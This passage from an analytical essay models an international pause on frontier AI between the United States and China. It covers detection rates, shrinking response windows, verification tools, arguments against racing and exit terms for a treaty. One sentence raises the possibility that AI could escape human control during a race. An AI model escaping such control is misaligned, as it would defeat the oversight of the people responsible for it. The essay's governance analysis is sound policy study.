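A one-in-three chance of being caught can thus deter a government, because it would lose so much if caught. But if it cheats anyway, the breakout still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring protects a country by deterring its rival, so it gives poor protection against a leader who miscalculates or wants control more than the model assumes. To reduce the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring. In the example, each would lose 5.2 points at the start of the pause as a result, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 points more than a race.

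Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed, since a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. At the minimum level of monitoring, 32 per cent detection, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating, and any doubt makes cheating the better choice. Required trust is therefore 100 per cent. Raising detection to 40 per cent would lower required trust to 57 per cent. The extra monitoring would reduce the agreement's value to each country from 1.64 to 1.35 points, which is still more than the 1.0 each would get from racing.

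### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's analysis, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, the follower makes 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

The countries stop making their AI more capable during the pause, but they keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project that begins two years into the pause starts from the same technology as one that begins on the first day, but its research is four times as fast. It catches the leader in 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

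The victim needs the same 32 per cent chance of detection within this shorter response window, so monitoring has to find cheating at a faster rate. If the monthly rate of detection is m and the window lasts w months, the chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The minimum rate is therefore

m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring at this rate costs each country 27m points.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
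|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will give up more than 1.5 points for monitoring. Monitoring at that limit is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. In the example, the window falls to this length at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

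Plan A's pause would last 60 months. The two pauses are only roughly comparable, because Gan's begins earlier in AI development, when systems can automate machine-learning engineering but do not yet match top scientists.

### What changes the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
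| The victim takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | It never starts |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It never starts |

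In the example, month 31.8 is close to the end of the three-year pause. After that, a side that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

A two-month delay in responding to a violation shortens the agreement by eight months. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to resume its own atmospheric tests. Staying ready to restart AI development would shorten the delay, but as with nuclear tests, it could look like preparation to break the agreement.

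Matching safety research makes the pause safer, which raises C to 2.6. Both countries then have less to gain from cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring. Gan assumes that safety research does not speed up capability research. In practice, many safety methods also advance capabilities, so a follower might use the agreed research to catch up faster.

Near-equal rivals have less time because the follower can advance without copying the leader. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make even an agreement between such rivals possible at the start.

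American limits on chip sales to China may therefore lengthen the window and make a pause safer for the United States. Plan A's transparency could have the opposite effect, since published research is easier to copy. In Gan's calculation for a leader that pauses alone, halving the rate at which methods spread adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, so the effect of transparency could be larger than that of the chip limits.

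The monitoring cost in the model covers only resources and leaves out the loss of security from inspection that Coe and Vaynman described. If that loss were three quarters as large as the monitoring cost, the agreement in the example could not start.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

Detection deters a cheat only if the victim would restart its programme. In the main example it would, because R (1.0) is greater than S (0.6). These payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the chance is 80 per cent in the more dangerous scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

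At that level, R falls to 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. S is at least 0, because one country's advance is no more dangerous than a race between two, so the victim would do better to keep waiting even as its rival took the lead. A rival that knows this can cheat without fear of being caught, and no amount of monitoring can deter it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart one becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then be sustained until month 10.4, but nothing in the model deters cheating during the first six months. If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is much lower, at 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the first day. However, cooperation is then worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

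In Conitzer's game, a worse shared disaster made restraint easier. In a pause between the United States and China, it also weakens the threat that enforces restraint, because each country would be threatening to resume a race it fears. Plan A's kill switches might help, because a country could destroy its rival's new data centres instead of resuming the race.

### How much depends on the assumptions

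Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The dates therefore show how the parts of an agreement affect one another, but they are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

An especially important assumption in the model is that a follower's breakout is decisive once it passes the frozen leader. Yet if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because it has much more compute. In this case, cheating is worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack or a diplomatic confrontation.

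The estimated benefit of pausing is also uncertain. In the simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A joint pause with safety research lowers this to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months and 7 per cent if it lasts 24. A 12-month pause by the leading country alone lowers it to 29 per cent, nearly as much as a joint pause of the same length. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

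### Which checks exist now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify many possible agreements, even under pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology. Existing hardware is enough for some of them. Governments would probably need a few years of serious effort, and new monitoring equipment, before they could check compliance with rules on how data centres develop and run AI.

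| What inspectors need to know | What they can use now | What others have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared data centre holds | Visits and purchase records | Chips that can prove where they are |
| What the chips are computing | Company records, which may be false | Devices that confirm declared training runs without revealing the model |
| Whether anyone is hiding chips | Intelligence and sales records | A register that follows every advanced chip from the factory |
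| Whether researchers have found a better method | Publications and interviews | Compulsory research transparency, which a secret team could ignore |
| Whether a model is dangerous | Tests of its behaviour | A way of reading its internal workings that both sides accept |

The last check is the furthest from ready. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently. Researchers are trying to work out how AI models reach their results, but their methods do not yet provide evidence the whole field would accept.

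Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are more optimistic about a simpler limit. They would cap the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They believe these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken them and say that the political will is lacking.

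Even if a count of chips covered 99 per cent of compute, a hidden project using the remaining 1 per cent could matter if it started close to the frontier and had access to published research. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is worth only about 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, but the follower still catches up in a year with the help of what it copies.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot replace trust. Each side would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. His objection is convincing for an agreement signed now, but less so for one planned for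 2029, if governments start building those systems soon.

### The case for an agreement

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking. Supporters of racing expect the first country to control it to gain lasting power over all others. Their view amounts to a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 0.

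Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower R from 2 to 1 because a race is more dangerous than its supporters acknowledge. AI could escape human control, but a race also carries risks that would remain even if AI obeyed its owners. For example, a rival that expects to lose might start a preventive war, or AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by finding hidden missiles and submarines. A race would also undermine safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a country that cannot stop gains little from a warning that a system is unsafe.

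They then lower T from 4 to 3 because winning may bring less power than expected. A small lead might not be decisive, and a large one would be hard to keep while rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. T now equals C, so a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

However, those numbers alone do not justify restraint, because a country with these payoffs still does better by racing if its rival might race (R is 1 and S is 0). The argument therefore depends on whether a country can change what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and that talk of an inevitable race can cause one. They also want verification and strong penalties, which would lower T below C.

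They consider threats of sabotage as an alternative to a treaty. Under a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would disable any rival project that seemed close to dominance. They think this might gain some time but would not work permanently, because better chips and methods would eventually let developers do without large, visible data centres. The scheme could also lead to war if one country attacked a data centre by mistake.

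### Fears of cheating on both sides

American opponents of restraint fear that China would sign and then continue in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that, in its scenario, a covert project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That is far below the 68 per cent at which cheating becomes worthwhile under Gan's formula. But the formula applies only if a country caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement. If the United States would do no more than protest, even a 10 per cent chance could be attractive.

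A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. China's declared programme would have to slow down too, so the objection is strongest if China can close the gap by means the agreement allows. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. He also points out that developers could still improve their data and methods under a cap on training compute. A follower might gain more from those improvements than the leader would.

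China also has reasons to doubt the United States. Xi said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His remark suggests that Beijing fears being left behind, though he did not name the United States or accuse it of planning to cheat. Chinese officials could also point out that the United States left the Iran agreement while inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance, that it still restricts chip sales to China, and that the US government's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

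The leader's cheating may be the more urgent problem. Gan's main example assumes that China would always have 12 months to answer an American breakout. If China's window also shrinks as compute grows, and an advance equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement is supportable only to month 12.4. China would then need to monitor the United States more closely than the United States monitored China.

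### How a pause would end

A country is more likely to sign if it knows how it can leave. Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly covered withdrawal by a single member.

For AI, he recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The obvious alternatives each have a weakness. If a treaty simply expires, developers can prepare for the last day and then rush ahead. If a council of experts decides when to resume, governments may refuse to let it overrule them. If any country can veto the restart, the pause may continue after the danger has passed.

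Finke would also let a country withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave before the newcomer overtook them. The notice would also give the other members far more time to prepare than the Soviet Union gave before its 1961 nuclear tests.

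Shorter pauses would make secret cheating less rewarding. In Gan's main example, a pause of less than 12 months would end before a follower could catch up, even if nobody detected its secret project. A second pause that began a year after the first would have to last less than 8.6 months, because the follower would have more compute by then. Before agreeing to a second pause, the leader would also need to confirm that the follower had not used the first to advance.
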